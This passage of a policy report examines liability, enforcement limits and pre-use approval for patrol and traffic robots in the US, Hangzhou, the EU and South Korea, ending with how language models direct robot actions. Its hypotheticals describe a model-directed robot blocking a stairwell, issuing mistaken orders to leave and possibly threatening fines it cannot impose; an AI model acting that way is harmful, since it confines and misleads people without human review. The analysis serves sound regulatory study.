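|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence: the security firm | The driver was careless. The firm will blame him for squeezing past. | The five-minute rule was careless. The firm will say it did not foresee sleeping customers. | The firm tested, instructed or supervised the model carelessly. The firm will say it could not foresee this choice. |
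| False imprisonment: the security firm | The driver meant to confine him. She will say she wanted him to leave. | The rule's authors knew it would trap people. They will say the robot stopped by the stairs by chance. | Someone at the firm meant to confine him or knew it would happen. Nobody chose the position. |
| Product liability: the robot maker | The robot had a defect, such as a camera that hid the stairs. The robot did what the driver told it to do. | The robot could not recognize exits. The maker will blame the rule the firm chose. | The model, or the limits around it, were defective. The robot maker and the model company will blame each other. |
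| Injury claim under state law: the city | City staff were careless in overseeing the firm. The city will point to its contractor. | The garage manager, if a city employee, approved a careless rule. The city will call the rule a policy choice. | City staff approved the model without checking it. The city will say no employee moved the robot. |
| Section 1983: an individual | The driver seized him unreasonably. If she is a police officer, she will claim qualified immunity. | The rule's authors caused an unreasonable seizure. They had never heard of him. | The supervisor saw the seizure and allowed it. She may not have been watching. |
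| Section 1983: the city | City policy caused the seizure. One driver's mistake is not a policy. | The written rule was city policy. He must show that an official with final authority adopted it. | The instruction to keep the garage safe was city policy. It did not tell the model to block anyone. |

If the robot is teleoperated, the man's best claim is negligence. The driver could see the stairs and had a duty to watch for them, and the driver's employer had insurance. Claims against the city are weak, as they would be if a human guard had made the same mistake.

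The man has an unusually good claim against the city because the robot was scripted. Plaintiffs often have trouble proving a policy because cities rarely write down instructions that violate people's rights, but here the five-minute rule is in writing. If the city's garage director had signed it, the man would not need to argue at length about what the city tolerated.

Liability is harder to establish when a model directs the robot. No officer or guard decided to detain the man, which weakens claims that depend on intent. No one wrote a rule about sleeping customers, so he has little to cite as a policy. And the company that built the wheels and brakes may not have built the model that chose "hold position".

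The plaintiff can overcome some of these problems. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, and the firm could foresee blocked exits. Carelessness is harder to prove because he must show what a careful firm would have done, and there is no settled standard for testing a security robot's language model. His expert would want to run the same image through the same model, but the company may since have replaced it.

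He could also argue that the defect lies outside the model. The maker could have programmed the robot's ordinary software to keep it from stopping within two meters of an exit, whatever the model's output. A jury can understand that alternative design, and he can blame one company for leaving it out without explaining how the model works.

Without the broken wrist, a man wrongly detained by a model-directed robot has a much weaker claim. Negligence and product liability usually require physical injury or property damage, so he would recover little or nothing for a fright and a lost half hour. False imprisonment and Section 1983 can compensate for a wrongful detention without injury, but they require a person who acted deliberately. He can therefore be left with little or no compensation under any of these laws. Wrongful detention without physical injury is probably the most common mistake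 such a robot will make.

### What it would cost to close the gap

Lawmakers could make operators of patrol robots strictly liable for the physical harm the robots do, so that victims would not have to prove fault. California already does this to owners for dog bites, with exceptions for police dogs, and an owner cannot avoid liability by arguing that the dog decided to bite. Victims of robots would likewise not have to argue over what a model's designers could foresee. The operator could then recover the money from the robot maker or model company through an indemnity clause in their contract. However, careful operators would pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and would pass the expense on to customers. The law would also need a fixed payment, say $1,000, for people who are wrongfully detained but not physically injured.

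A victim who is owed compensation will collect little from a company with no money. Knightscope had $11.4 million in cash at the end of March 2026, after its operations had used $11.6 million in three months, and its auditors doubted that it could stay in business. Compulsory insurance would protect victims if an operator or maker failed. South Korea already requires it for some robots, and the EU has extended its product liability rules to software, as a later section explains.

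Insurers would have trouble pricing coverage for patrol robots. Knightscope's 2016 figures amount to one reported injury in about 35,000 hours, or one every 12 years for a robot that patrols eight hours a night. But even if the company heard about every accident, a single injury is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 6,000 hours to one in more than a million. Early premiums would probably be high because insurers charge extra for uncertainty, but premiums should fall as claims data accumulates. Lawmakers could speed this up by requiring operators to report injuries publicly.

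A third option is to require a named human operator for every robot, with the power to stop it and legal responsibility for what it does. This gives a victim someone to sue, as Arizona's delivery law gave Perez, and gives the operator a reason to watch the robot. It is also the most expensive option. 404 Media put the average private guard's pay at about $40,000 a year. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time workers, or about $168,000 in wages. If each operator watches ten robots, that is $16,800 per robot, four-fifths of the $21,000 that San Antonio's airport would have paid for a year's rental. Assigning fifty robots to each operator would cut the cost to about $3,400 per robot, but she could not really supervise them, and the law would blame a low-paid employee for decisions she never saw. Any such law should limit the number of robots per operator and keep the employer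 liable for her mistakes.

The cheapest measure is to require operators to keep logs. For a model-directed robot, the log would hold the image, the instructions, the model's version and reply, and the operator's commands. If a robot has 200 encounters a night and each needs a megabyte, a year of logs would take up 73 gigabytes and cost tens of dollars to store. Privacy is the larger concern, since the operator would be keeping pictures of thousands of people who did nothing wrong. Lawmakers could require operators to seal the logs, open them only for complaints and audits, and delete them after a fixed time. In California that time should be longer than six months, the deadline for a claim against a city. With a two-week limit, the evidence would be deleted long before then.

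The duty to keep a log also needs a penalty. If a firm cannot produce the log, a court should presume that the log would have supported the victim. That rule would have pressed Knightscope to show what its sensors recorded at Stanford, and firms would no longer benefit from keeping no records. With the log, Perez would also know whether a person or a program put the robot into reverse.

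## Hangzhou: traffic robots without enforcement powers

Traffic police robots in Hangzhou, a large city in eastern China, may speak to people and record them, but only human officers may penalize anyone. This limit applies before any harm occurs, unlike injury law, which decides who pays after a robot has hurt someone. On May 1, 2026, the start of a busy national holiday, the police put 15 humanoid robots on duty around West Lake, the city's main tourist area, and at major intersections.

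### What the robots see, say and signal

Hangzhou's traffic robot, the T2, is made by the local company SUPCON Information. It stands 1.88 meters tall, weighs 98 kilograms and rolls on wheels. Its design, with a black police cap and a reflective vest, copies the uniform of the Hangzhou traffic police. According to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story, its cameras, radar and onboard computer detect e-bike riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles stopped over the line and pedestrians crossing against the signal.

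When the software detects a violation, the robot addresses the person through a directional loudspeaker (Xu, 2026, *全国首支机器人交警中队,正式上岗*). *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), a People's Daily report reprinted by the Hangzhou government, gives an example from an evening rush hour: "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line." The robot asked the rider to back up, and he did. If someone ignores three reminders, the system saves a record and sends it to a warning center run by the traffic police.

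The robots use their arms to make eight standard police gestures, such as stop and turn left, in time with the traffic lights. Cao Hui, who heads SUPCON's center for unmanned systems, told Reuters that the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between preset positions at their intersections without remote control. Police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform, and an emergency function connects passers-by to the local police.

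The robot uses a language model to talk with pedestrians, who can tap "Talk to Me" on its screen and ask for directions. The model answers using the robot's location and live traffic data. According to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025), an earlier Hangzhou robot, Hangxing No 1, went on duty in December 2025 with spoken reminders but no language model, which its developers planned to add later.

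The T2's directions are model-directed and its gestures are scripted. It is unclear whether the language model composes any of the reminders, since image-recognition software finds the violation and a fixed template could supply the sentence, with a description such as "in black" filled in from the camera.

### Who may penalize

China's Road Traffic Safety Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法*, 2021) gives police traffic departments and their officers the power to penalize violations. A pedestrian or e-bike rider who breaks a traffic rule faces a formal warning or a fine of 5 to 50 yuan (about $0.70 to $7). An officer can impose either penalty on the spot but must hand over a written decision stating the facts and legal basis, with the officer's signature or seal. Officers on duty must also wear uniform and carry police identification. Of these conditions, a robot can meet only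 the uniform requirement.

"Warning" is a misleading word for what the robots do, because this law lists warnings as a penalty, along with fines and detention. Xu's Chinese report mostly uses milder words that mean "persuade" and "remind."

The Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, covers the step after the reminder. It lets government agencies collect evidence with automatic monitoring equipment, but an agency must review the recording before using it to penalize anyone. The traffic law also lets police penalize the owner of a motor vehicle based on camera records, but that provision does not mention pedestrians or e-bike riders, the people the robots mostly speak to. The People's Daily figures cover reminders and questions answered but not fines, so they do not show what the police do with the records.

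Chinese police used civilian traffic assistants long before they used robots, and the robots have much the same job. Ministry of Public Security rules from 2008 let the assistants discourage violations, report problems and help the public, but not impose penalties. In Shanghai, two humanoids direct traffic near an exhibition center. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) calls them "auxiliary police officers", a title used for human assistants.

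### Law or practice

The rule is partly law and partly practice. The law reserves penalties for officers, so Hangzhou could not let a robot issue fines just by changing its software. But the traffic law does not mention robots, and the number of reminders is a setting that the police could cut from three to one.

Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, writes that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. That is correct, but officers routinely use equipment to exercise those powers. An officer who may lawfully stop a rider can do it with a barrier, and nothing in the traffic law clearly prevents the officer from sending a robot to block the rider. The robots do not stop people because the police have chosen not to use them that way.

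Other cities may choose differently. Shenzhen plans to use robots to assist with drunk-driving checks, initial accident response and evidence collection, according to Shenzhen Government Online. A drunk-driving check begins by stopping a driver who may have done nothing wrong. Little changes if the robot only holds the breath-testing device while an officer stands beside it. But if the robot waves the driver over and decides who takes the test, it would control the encounter until the last step, and "no enforcement power" would describe only that step.

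The robot's arm signals raise a smaller legal problem. Under the traffic law, an officer's directions count as a traffic signal, and people must follow them when an officer is directing traffic at the scene. A robot's gestures have no such status. Synchronizing the arms with the lights avoids the problem, because a driver who obeys the light also obeys the robot. If the two ever disagreed, the driver should follow the light.

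Lawmakers could write the division into the revised draft of the traffic law. Article 8 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, in an unofficial translation, promotes advanced equipment and a higher "intelligence level" in road safety. The article would encourage the use of more robots without limiting what they may do.

### The cameras and who checks them

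The State Council's national regulation on public video systems, *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), has been in force since April 1, 2025. It covers systems that use cameras "installed" in public places for public security. It was written with fixed cameras in mind, but it also covers cameras on trains and city buses, so a moving camera can fall under it. It is uncertain whether the regulation covers a robot that police deploy at an intersection.

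If it does, the operator must put up clear signs, limit the angle and range of the cameras to what public safety requires, and register the system with the local police within 30 days of switching it on. The operator must keep the video for at least 30 days and then delete it once it has served its purpose. Anyone who looks up footage must record their name, employer and reason. These duties are more specific than any that bound the American garage operators in earlier sections, and the retention rule would have protected evidence that Knightscope's two-week clause lets the company delete.

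The regulation's main weakness is that the police supervise compliance even when they run the cameras themselves. It tells police agencies to supervise their staff internally and lets anyone report abuse, but it does not require a public draft, a comment period or a vote by elected representatives. New York's police at least had to publish their policies, and an outside inspector general criticized how they did so. The regulation also covers only video (lcbackerblog, *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System*, 2025), although a robot that answers questions also picks up voices.

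Fifteen robots add few cameras to a Chinese city center that already has many. The more serious concern is that police can combine them with other machines, and a limit on penalties does not restrict how much the combined network records. In March 2026 Hangzhou started a patrol unit of robot dogs, drones and unmanned vehicles at West Lake that share data in real time, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou deploys first AI-powered patrol unit at West Lake* (2026).

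### The case for the robots

Police say the robots mainly relieve officers, who otherwise spend hours at intersections blowing whistles and repeating the same instructions. Chen Sanchuan, deputy head of a traffic squadron in central Hangzhou, told People's Daily that the robots free officers to handle accidents and emergencies. Cao argues that they improve safety, since a timely reminder can correct a rider before a bad habit forms, and that a reminder burdens the rider less than a fine.

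By August, SUPCON reported that the 15 robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and that monthly cases of helmetless riding and vehicles crossing stop lines had fallen by more than 40 percent. Reuters could not verify either figure, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions. A citywide drop of 40 percent would be impressive, but riders may behave better only within sight of a robot. As with garage robots, only a comparison with places that have no robot could show which is happening. The police could also check whether riders keep their helmets on a few streets later.

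The count of warnings is also puzzling. People's Daily reported about 25,000 in late June, after eight weeks. To reach 170,000 by August 20, the same robots would have had to issue nearly six times as many in the next eight weeks. Longer hours, more sensitive detection, or a change in what SUPCON counts could explain the jump.

At first the robots also caused some of the disorder they were meant to prevent, because crowds stood in streets and crosswalks to film them, according to The Independent's *China deploys country’s first robot police squad* (2026).

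### The sleeping man and the polite order

Under Hangzhou's rule, the garage robot could film the man asleep by the stairs and speak to him, but it could not fine or detain him. Chinese law would not treat the garage as a special place, because the traffic law's definition of a road includes public parking lots.

The rule helps with the blocked stairs only if "enforcement" includes standing in someone's way. The police would need to say that it does, and engineers would need to build the restriction into the movement software, because a language model that selects "hold position" does not select it as an enforcement action.

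It helps much less with the order to leave. The man has paid and may lawfully refuse, but he has just woken to a large machine accusing him of trespassing, and he does not know that it has no power over him. In Hangzhou the robot's police cap and vest would suggest that it does. eWeek's *China Deploys 'Robot Police' to Manage Holiday Traffic Surge* reported Chen as saying that people accept the robots' reminders more willingly because they are "objective and direct". If he is right, people will also be more willing to obey a robot's mistaken orders. Many people likewise obey private guards without knowing how little authority the guards have.

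The harm a mistaken reminder does depends on what the person is told to do. SUPCON says its violation detection is more than 95 percent accurate. If that meant that up to 5 percent of reminders were wrong, the robots would have given up to 8,500 mistaken ones by August. Most would have done little harm, because a rider who is already behind the line can see that and stay put. But the man in the garage would lose a night's shelter he had paid for if he obeyed a mistaken reminder. A camera can also see whether a rider is wearing a helmet, but not whether the man has paid.

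Hangzhou's procedure is meant to keep humans in charge of serious decisions, but it would miss his case for another reason. The police receive a record only after a person has ignored three reminders, so a human may review the cases of people who refuse but not of those who obey. If the man picks up his bag and leaves after the first order, no human reviews the mistake, and he has no penalty or written decision to appeal.

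If he sleeps through the reminders, he is worse off, because he has "ignored" three of them in perhaps a minute and the police receive a file describing him as an uncooperative trespasser. The officer who opens it has the enforcement powers the robot lacked and a false reason to use them. EFF warned about this in American policing, where a robot that cannot hurt anyone can still summon officers who can, and "calling the police on someone can prove equally deadly". As with a call from a private firm, the officer's review protects the man only if someone checks the payment records first.

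Denying a robot enforcement powers works about equally well whether the robot is teleoperated or scripted, though for different reasons. If an officer speaks through the robot, the order is arguably the officer's own, and the city should have to identify the officer and let the person addressed question the order. If the robot plays a recording, lawyers can check beforehand that the text is a request and does not claim a power to remove anyone. A language model told only to "remind" people could threaten someone with a fine that the robot has no power to impose, and that person would have no way to know this.

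Some proposals, examined in a later section, would let only humans speak through police robots. Two smaller changes to Hangzhou's approach could protect people better. The robot could be required to tell anyone it asks to leave that it cannot make them go and that they can press a button to speak to an officer. The police could also review a random sample of the encounters in which people obeyed to see whether each person had done anything wrong. With 170,000 reminders, a sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

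## The European Union and South Korea: approval before use

Hangzhou's police limit what a robot may do to people but decide for themselves whether it is fit for the street. In the European Union and South Korea, lawmakers have set standards that a robot must meet before anyone uses it. South Korea has a single certificate for robots that travel outdoors. The EU has several overlapping laws, none written specifically for patrol robots. To see how they work together, suppose a company sells a robot like the K5 to police departments and shopping malls in an EU country.

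### Live face recognition

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of AI. Since February 2, 2025, it has barred police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, except in three situations. In practice, the ban mostly concerns cameras that scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compare them with a database. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of mobile cameras that police install in a shopping mall to identify wanted people. A patrol robot that scanned faces for the police would be doing the same thing.

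The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions narrow. Police may use live recognition to search for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in a serious crime from a fixed list, provided the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to *Article 5*.

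A country must pass a law allowing these exceptions before its police can use them. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use, normally in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* sets out. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the results. An ordinary patrol could not meet these conditions, so EU police could not use a robot to check everyone in a park against a list of persons of interest, as Huntington Park's robot could be used to do.

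The ban works equally well for teleoperated, scripted and model-directed robots, because an inspector only has to check whether the software compared faces. It covers private firms only when they work for the police. A mall that scans faces for its own purposes must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which usually requires each person's explicit consent.

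Police have more freedom with recorded video. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, they may run stored footage through face recognition if the search is linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They need approval within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect from verifiable facts. They may not take action against anyone on the match alone.

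### Which patrol robots are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, many of which the law defines by a list of uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Two entries matter for patrol robots. The biometrics entry covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, whether the user is a police department or a mall. The law enforcement entry covers five uses by police or on their behalf, including profiling people during an investigation and assessing whether someone is likely to offend.

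A robot that patrols, films and raises alerts does not appear on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page gives examples from draft guidance that the Commission, the EU's executive body, published in May 2026. License-plate readers, weapon detectors and software that detects running or a fighting stance are not high-risk under the law enforcement entry. Software that checks whether motorcyclists wear helmets is not high-risk either, so Hangzhou's traffic robots would mostly be exempt from the duties for high-risk systems. A robot that looks for armed people at a crime scene is high-risk only if it has biometric functions.

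The boundary is hard to defend where software interprets moods. According to the AI Act Service Desk, police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" from a person's gait and face count as emotion recognition, because they infer anger. Two products could therefore raise the same alarm about the same man, but only the one that infers emotion would be high-risk. A language model blurs the distinction further, because it might describe a scene as "angry man near elevator" even though nobody designed it to recognize emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on the maker's intended purpose, so an occasional remark of this kind probably would not change the robot's status.

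The guidance also leaves open how to treat searches for a person by clothing, a problem New York's rules did not solve either. Police who follow a suspect from camera to camera by clothing color and body outline are not using biometrics. But the EU's definition of profiling includes evaluating a person's behavior, location or movements. If detectives searched a robot's written descriptions for every place where a man in a gray coat had slept, they would arguably be profiling him. The Commission's examples support either reading, since software that picks out suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data is high-risk, but software that links crimes by details such as clothing is not.

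The Commission's draft guidelines close some loopholes. Having a human approve a system's output does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk category. A private firm that does police work under contract counts as acting for the police. A maker also cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing a robot's software into a camera program, a description program and a decision program, because the Commission judges linked components by what they do together.

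### What high-risk duties require, and when

If the police version of the robot does profile people, its maker must manage the risks, test the system's accuracy, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that a person can override or stop it. For most listed uses, the maker checks its own compliance, and no outside body tests or approves the product before use. A regulator can fine a maker whose declaration of compliance was wrong.

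The police department must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the robot, check that the system is registered in an EU database, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, whereas Knightscope's terms let the company delete recordings after two weeks.

These rules are not specific enough for model-directed robots. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks, but for most systems it does not list what to record, so a log could comply without including the camera image, the instruction or the model's reply. The Act also sets no limit on how many robots one person may oversee.

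These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers on a patrol robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live face recognition by police | February 2, 2025 | Scanning faces in public places |
| Duty to disclose AI | August 2, 2026 | Conversation with people |
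| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Injuries and property damage |
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | Physical safety |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Police profiling, emotion recognition, face identification |
| High-risk AI rules for machines | By August 2, 2028 | AI that keeps the robot safe |

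The Omnibus also protects older products. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk robot before the December 2027 deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but a mall has no final deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but some robots already on patrol could remain exempt for much longer.

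A maker that replaces a scripted trigger with a language model has surely made a significant change. It is less clear whether replacing a language model with a newer version also counts. The maker would have a financial reason to call the update routine, much as New York's police called the K5 an enhancement of their cameras.

### The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI

The Omnibus did not delay the Act's transparency rule. It has applied since August 2, 2026, and the Commission published guidelines on it two weeks earlier (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Companies must design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

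The purpose of the rule supports an announcement, because a passer-by cannot see who is speaking through a robot. In Tempe, it could be software or staff in Oregon. A person who thinks a guard is watching may try to explain himself, and he needs to know if only a language model is listening. A maker might still argue against an announcement on the grounds that anyone can see it is a robot.

The rule also exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, unless the public uses them to report a crime. So a mall's robot may have to identify itself as an AI while a police robot giving the same order does not. This is backwards, since people have more reason to obey the police. The exemption makes sense for undercover work online, but not for a marked patrol robot, which works openly.

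### Machines that change by learning

The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including lathes and lawnmowers. It will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027, a date that lawmakers corrected from January 14, according to IBF Solutions, an engineering consultancy. A maker must assess the risks, design the machine to meet the requirements and attach the CE mark, the label that allows sale across the EU. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says the new law is meant to deal better with autonomous mobile machines and AI.

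Machines designed specially for military or police purposes are exempt, so a robot built only for a police force might not have to comply. A robot like the K5, which both malls and police rent, would have to.

The regulation requires the maker of a robot that moves by itself to address the risk of it hitting people. A supervisor must be able to stop the robot remotely. If software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the data must be kept for a year. A separate record of safety software versions must be kept for five years. These records are better than those the AI Act requires, but they cover safety functions such as braking, not what the robot says to people.

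The regulation is stricter about some learning machines, requiring an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, according to the European Parliament. Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether it covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that stopped learning after training. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) somewhat supports the narrower reading, since it describes machines that "can learn to perform new actions" while working in structured environments.

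Most language models on robots would fall outside the narrower reading because their internal settings stay fixed between updates. Even under the wider reading, outside assessment is required only where the learned software performs a safety function. If a language model chooses "hold position" and ordinary collision software does the braking, the maker can probably assess the whole robot itself.

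The Omnibus also takes machines out of the AI Act's product-safety regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that this moves the protection to another law rather than removing it. But the Commission has not yet written those rules, and *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French workplace insurance body EUROGIP, cautions that their effect will depend on the details. The listed uses, such as police profiling, stay under the AI Act even when the software runs on a robot.

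Updates are a weak point in the approval process. Under the new regulation, a "substantial modification" can be digital as well as physical, and Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that whoever modifies a machine must assess the risk. However, the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create or increase a danger, and that require new protective measures. A garage owner who installs unauthorized software could become legally responsible as a manufacturer. If a maker planned from the start to replace its language model every few months, those replacements would not count as substantial modifications.

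### Compensation under the new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it happens, and its rules give makers a reason to keep testing. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, so robots already on sale by then stay under a 1985 law. EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws, which may differ slightly.

As under American product liability law, the victim has to prove a defect that caused harm, but not carelessness. Four changes matter for patrol robots:

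1. Software counts as a product, including AI, whether it comes inside the machine or as an online service. A company that supplies a language model for a robot can be liable as the maker of a component.
2. The maker remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from something it still controls, such as an update or the failure to provide one.
3. If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
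4. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm once the victim shows that it is likely.

In the US, by contrast, a person harmed by a model-directed robot may have to explain what went wrong inside the model. The update rule also removes the advantage that a planned change has under the Machinery Regulation, because the maker is liable for a bad update whether or not it planned the change.

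The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover being wrongly ordered out of a building or kept in one. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm, including discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

### South Korea's certificate

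South Korean traffic law used to treat sidewalk robots as vehicles, which barred them from sidewalks, so companies needed temporary exemptions to test them. Two amendments ended this in 2023. The Road Traffic Act began to treat certified outdoor robots as pedestrians on October 19, and the amended Intelligent Robots Act, which created the certificate, took effect on November 17.

South Korea's law covers robots that drive themselves or that a person controls remotely, for deliveries and similar purposes. To be eligible for a certificate, a robot must weigh no more than 500 kilograms and travel at no more than 15 kilometers per hour. A designated institute runs 16 tests, which check, among other things, whether the robot keeps to its speed limit and operating area, detects obstacles, stops in an emergency and crosses safely at a crosswalk. A K5, at about 190 kilograms and 5 kilometers per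 hour, is well within the limits. San Francisco's permit sets a top speed about a third of South Korea's.

The operator must also carry insurance, or join a mutual fund, that covers injuries and property damage, so a victim can collect even if the robot company has run out of money. Traffic law also requires the operator to control the robot properly and not endanger others.

Patrol robots use the same certificate as delivery robots. HL Mando, a car-parts manufacturer, tested a patrol robot called Goalie in a park in Siheung, west of Seoul, under one of the temporary exemptions. The company announced in 2024 that Goalie had obtained the certificate, and the robot later patrolled in Gwanak, a district of Seoul. The certificate shows that Goalie can share a path with walkers, but not that it prevents crime or treats people fairly, since nobody tests for either.

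A 2023 change to South Korea's privacy law lets businesses film in public with moving cameras if they make the recording obvious, for example with a light or a sign, and the person filmed does not object. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI. The act distinguishes users from people whom the AI merely affects, so it is unclear whether a company must notify passers-by.

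### Approval compared with rules on use

Most of the American rules in earlier sections govern particular uses, such as killing someone, following a person onto a sidewalk or recording in a subway station. Requiring approval before use has several advantages over such rules. A small city does not need its own engineers to find out whether a robot can stop for a child. Testing also happens before anyone is injured, whereas a shopping center at Stanford learned how the K5 behaved around toddlers when a toddler got hurt. And a tester doesn't have to prove what anyone knew or intended, which is the hardest part of applying Massachusetts's proposed ban on restraint.

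Approval also removes local choice. In South Korea, a certified robot can use sidewalks across the country without a public vote on whether a neighborhood wants to be patrolled. EU law is similar, since a robot with a CE mark can be sold in every member state, though police still need legal authority for what they do with it. Residents or their representatives have to decide whether a city should send cameras to watch people living in tents, because a safety test does not settle that question.

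The more serious weakness is that a certificate describes the machine only as it was when tested. This matters little for a scripted robot, which follows the same rules until someone edits them. A teleoperated robot's brakes also stay the same, although its operators may change. With a model-directed robot, examiners see only a sample of its behavior, and the maker can replace the model a week later. Repeating all the physical tests after each update would be slow and expensive, and might lead makers to delay repairs.

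A better approach is to certify the robot's physical limits separately from the model's judgments. Ordinary software that the language model cannot alter would set the robot's top speed, its distance from people and the places where it may not stop. Examiners could test those limits once, and their certificate would remain valid when the model changed. To test the model's judgments, the maker could replay recorded scenes before each update, which a city could require by contract, and send the results to the certifying body. Replaying the scenes takes hours of computer time instead of weeks on a test track.

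### The garage in Europe and South Korea

In the EU, the robot that wakes the sleeping man in the garage example would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. The city's garage department is not a police force, and overstaying in a garage is usually a breach of its rules, not a crime. Even if the police ran the robot, "man camping near stairwell" describes behavior without identifying anyone, much like the Commission's examples of unusual movements. The Act would then not require the operator to keep logs or have a person oversee the robot.

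The transparency rule helps the man a little. If the robot announces that it is an AI, he learns that a guard may not have checked the accusation. The rule would probably not apply to a recorded warning, since playing a fixed message does not require AI, and it does not apply when a human is speaking.

The blocked stairs raise the question of whether the model that chooses where a robot stops is a safety component under the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent danger, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The model is not meant to protect anyone, but if it stops the robot in front of the only exit during a fire, people could die. On that reading, it would be a safety component and would face the stricter rules due in 2028. The maker could greatly weaken this argument by programming the robot never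 to stop near an exit.

If the man broke his wrist squeezing past a robot sold after December 9, he could sue the robot's maker and the model company under the new directive. He could also ask the court to order them to produce the image and the model's reply. If they had deleted these, he could argue that the court should presume a defect. If he was only frightened, the GDPR might be more useful. He could demand a copy of what the firm recorded about him, have "camping" corrected, and claim compensation for distress if the firm handled his data unlawfully. The EU's highest court has ruled that such harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but he would have to prove he suffered it.

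In South Korea, the insurance would be the man's best protection if he were injured. The certificate would help him less, because it is based on tests that a robot will stop before it hits someone, and the robot in the garage did stop, in front of the stairs. The filming rule would also do little for him, because it relies on people noticing the camera and objecting, and he was asleep. If he left by the ramp, a certified robot could follow him down the sidewalk with the legal status of a pedestrian. If the maker had replaced the five-minute rule with a language model the night before, the robot would probably keep its certificate, because its speed, brakes and obstacle sensors would still pass.

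## Robots directed by language models: test results and proposed rules

South Korea's certification tests cover a robot's speed, brakes and obstacle sensors, but not the judgment of a language model directing it. Researchers have begun to measure that judgment, and the Policing Project at New York University has proposed rules that would leave the most important choices to people.

### From camera image to movement

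A language model usually does not drive a robot's wheels itself. In a typical system, a decision goes through five steps:

1. Cameras and other sensors record the scene. Some systems turn the recording into text, such as "one person, lying down, three meters from stairs", while others send the picture itself to a model that accepts images.
2. Software adds a general instruction, such as keeping the garage safe, and a list of actions that the robot can perform.
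3. The language model returns words for the loudspeaker, an action from the list, or both.
4. Other software turns the action into movement and steers around obstacles.
5. Fixed limits, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from people, block any movement that would break them.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method for the third step, called SayCan. The language model estimates the probability that each action on the list is a sensible response to the instruction. A second estimate gives the probability that the robot can carry out that action from where it is. The robot multiplies the two and performs the action with the highest result.

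This could block a staircase. As an invented example, suppose the model scores "approach" at 0.5, "hold position" at 0.3 and "return to base" at 0.2, and the robot can easily do all three. It approaches the sleeping man. If a badly parked car cuts the chance of a successful approach to 0.4, the score for "approach" falls to 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), below the 0.3 for "hold position", so the robot stays where it is. If it is at the foot of the stairs, it blocks them, even though the model rated approaching the man as the better response.

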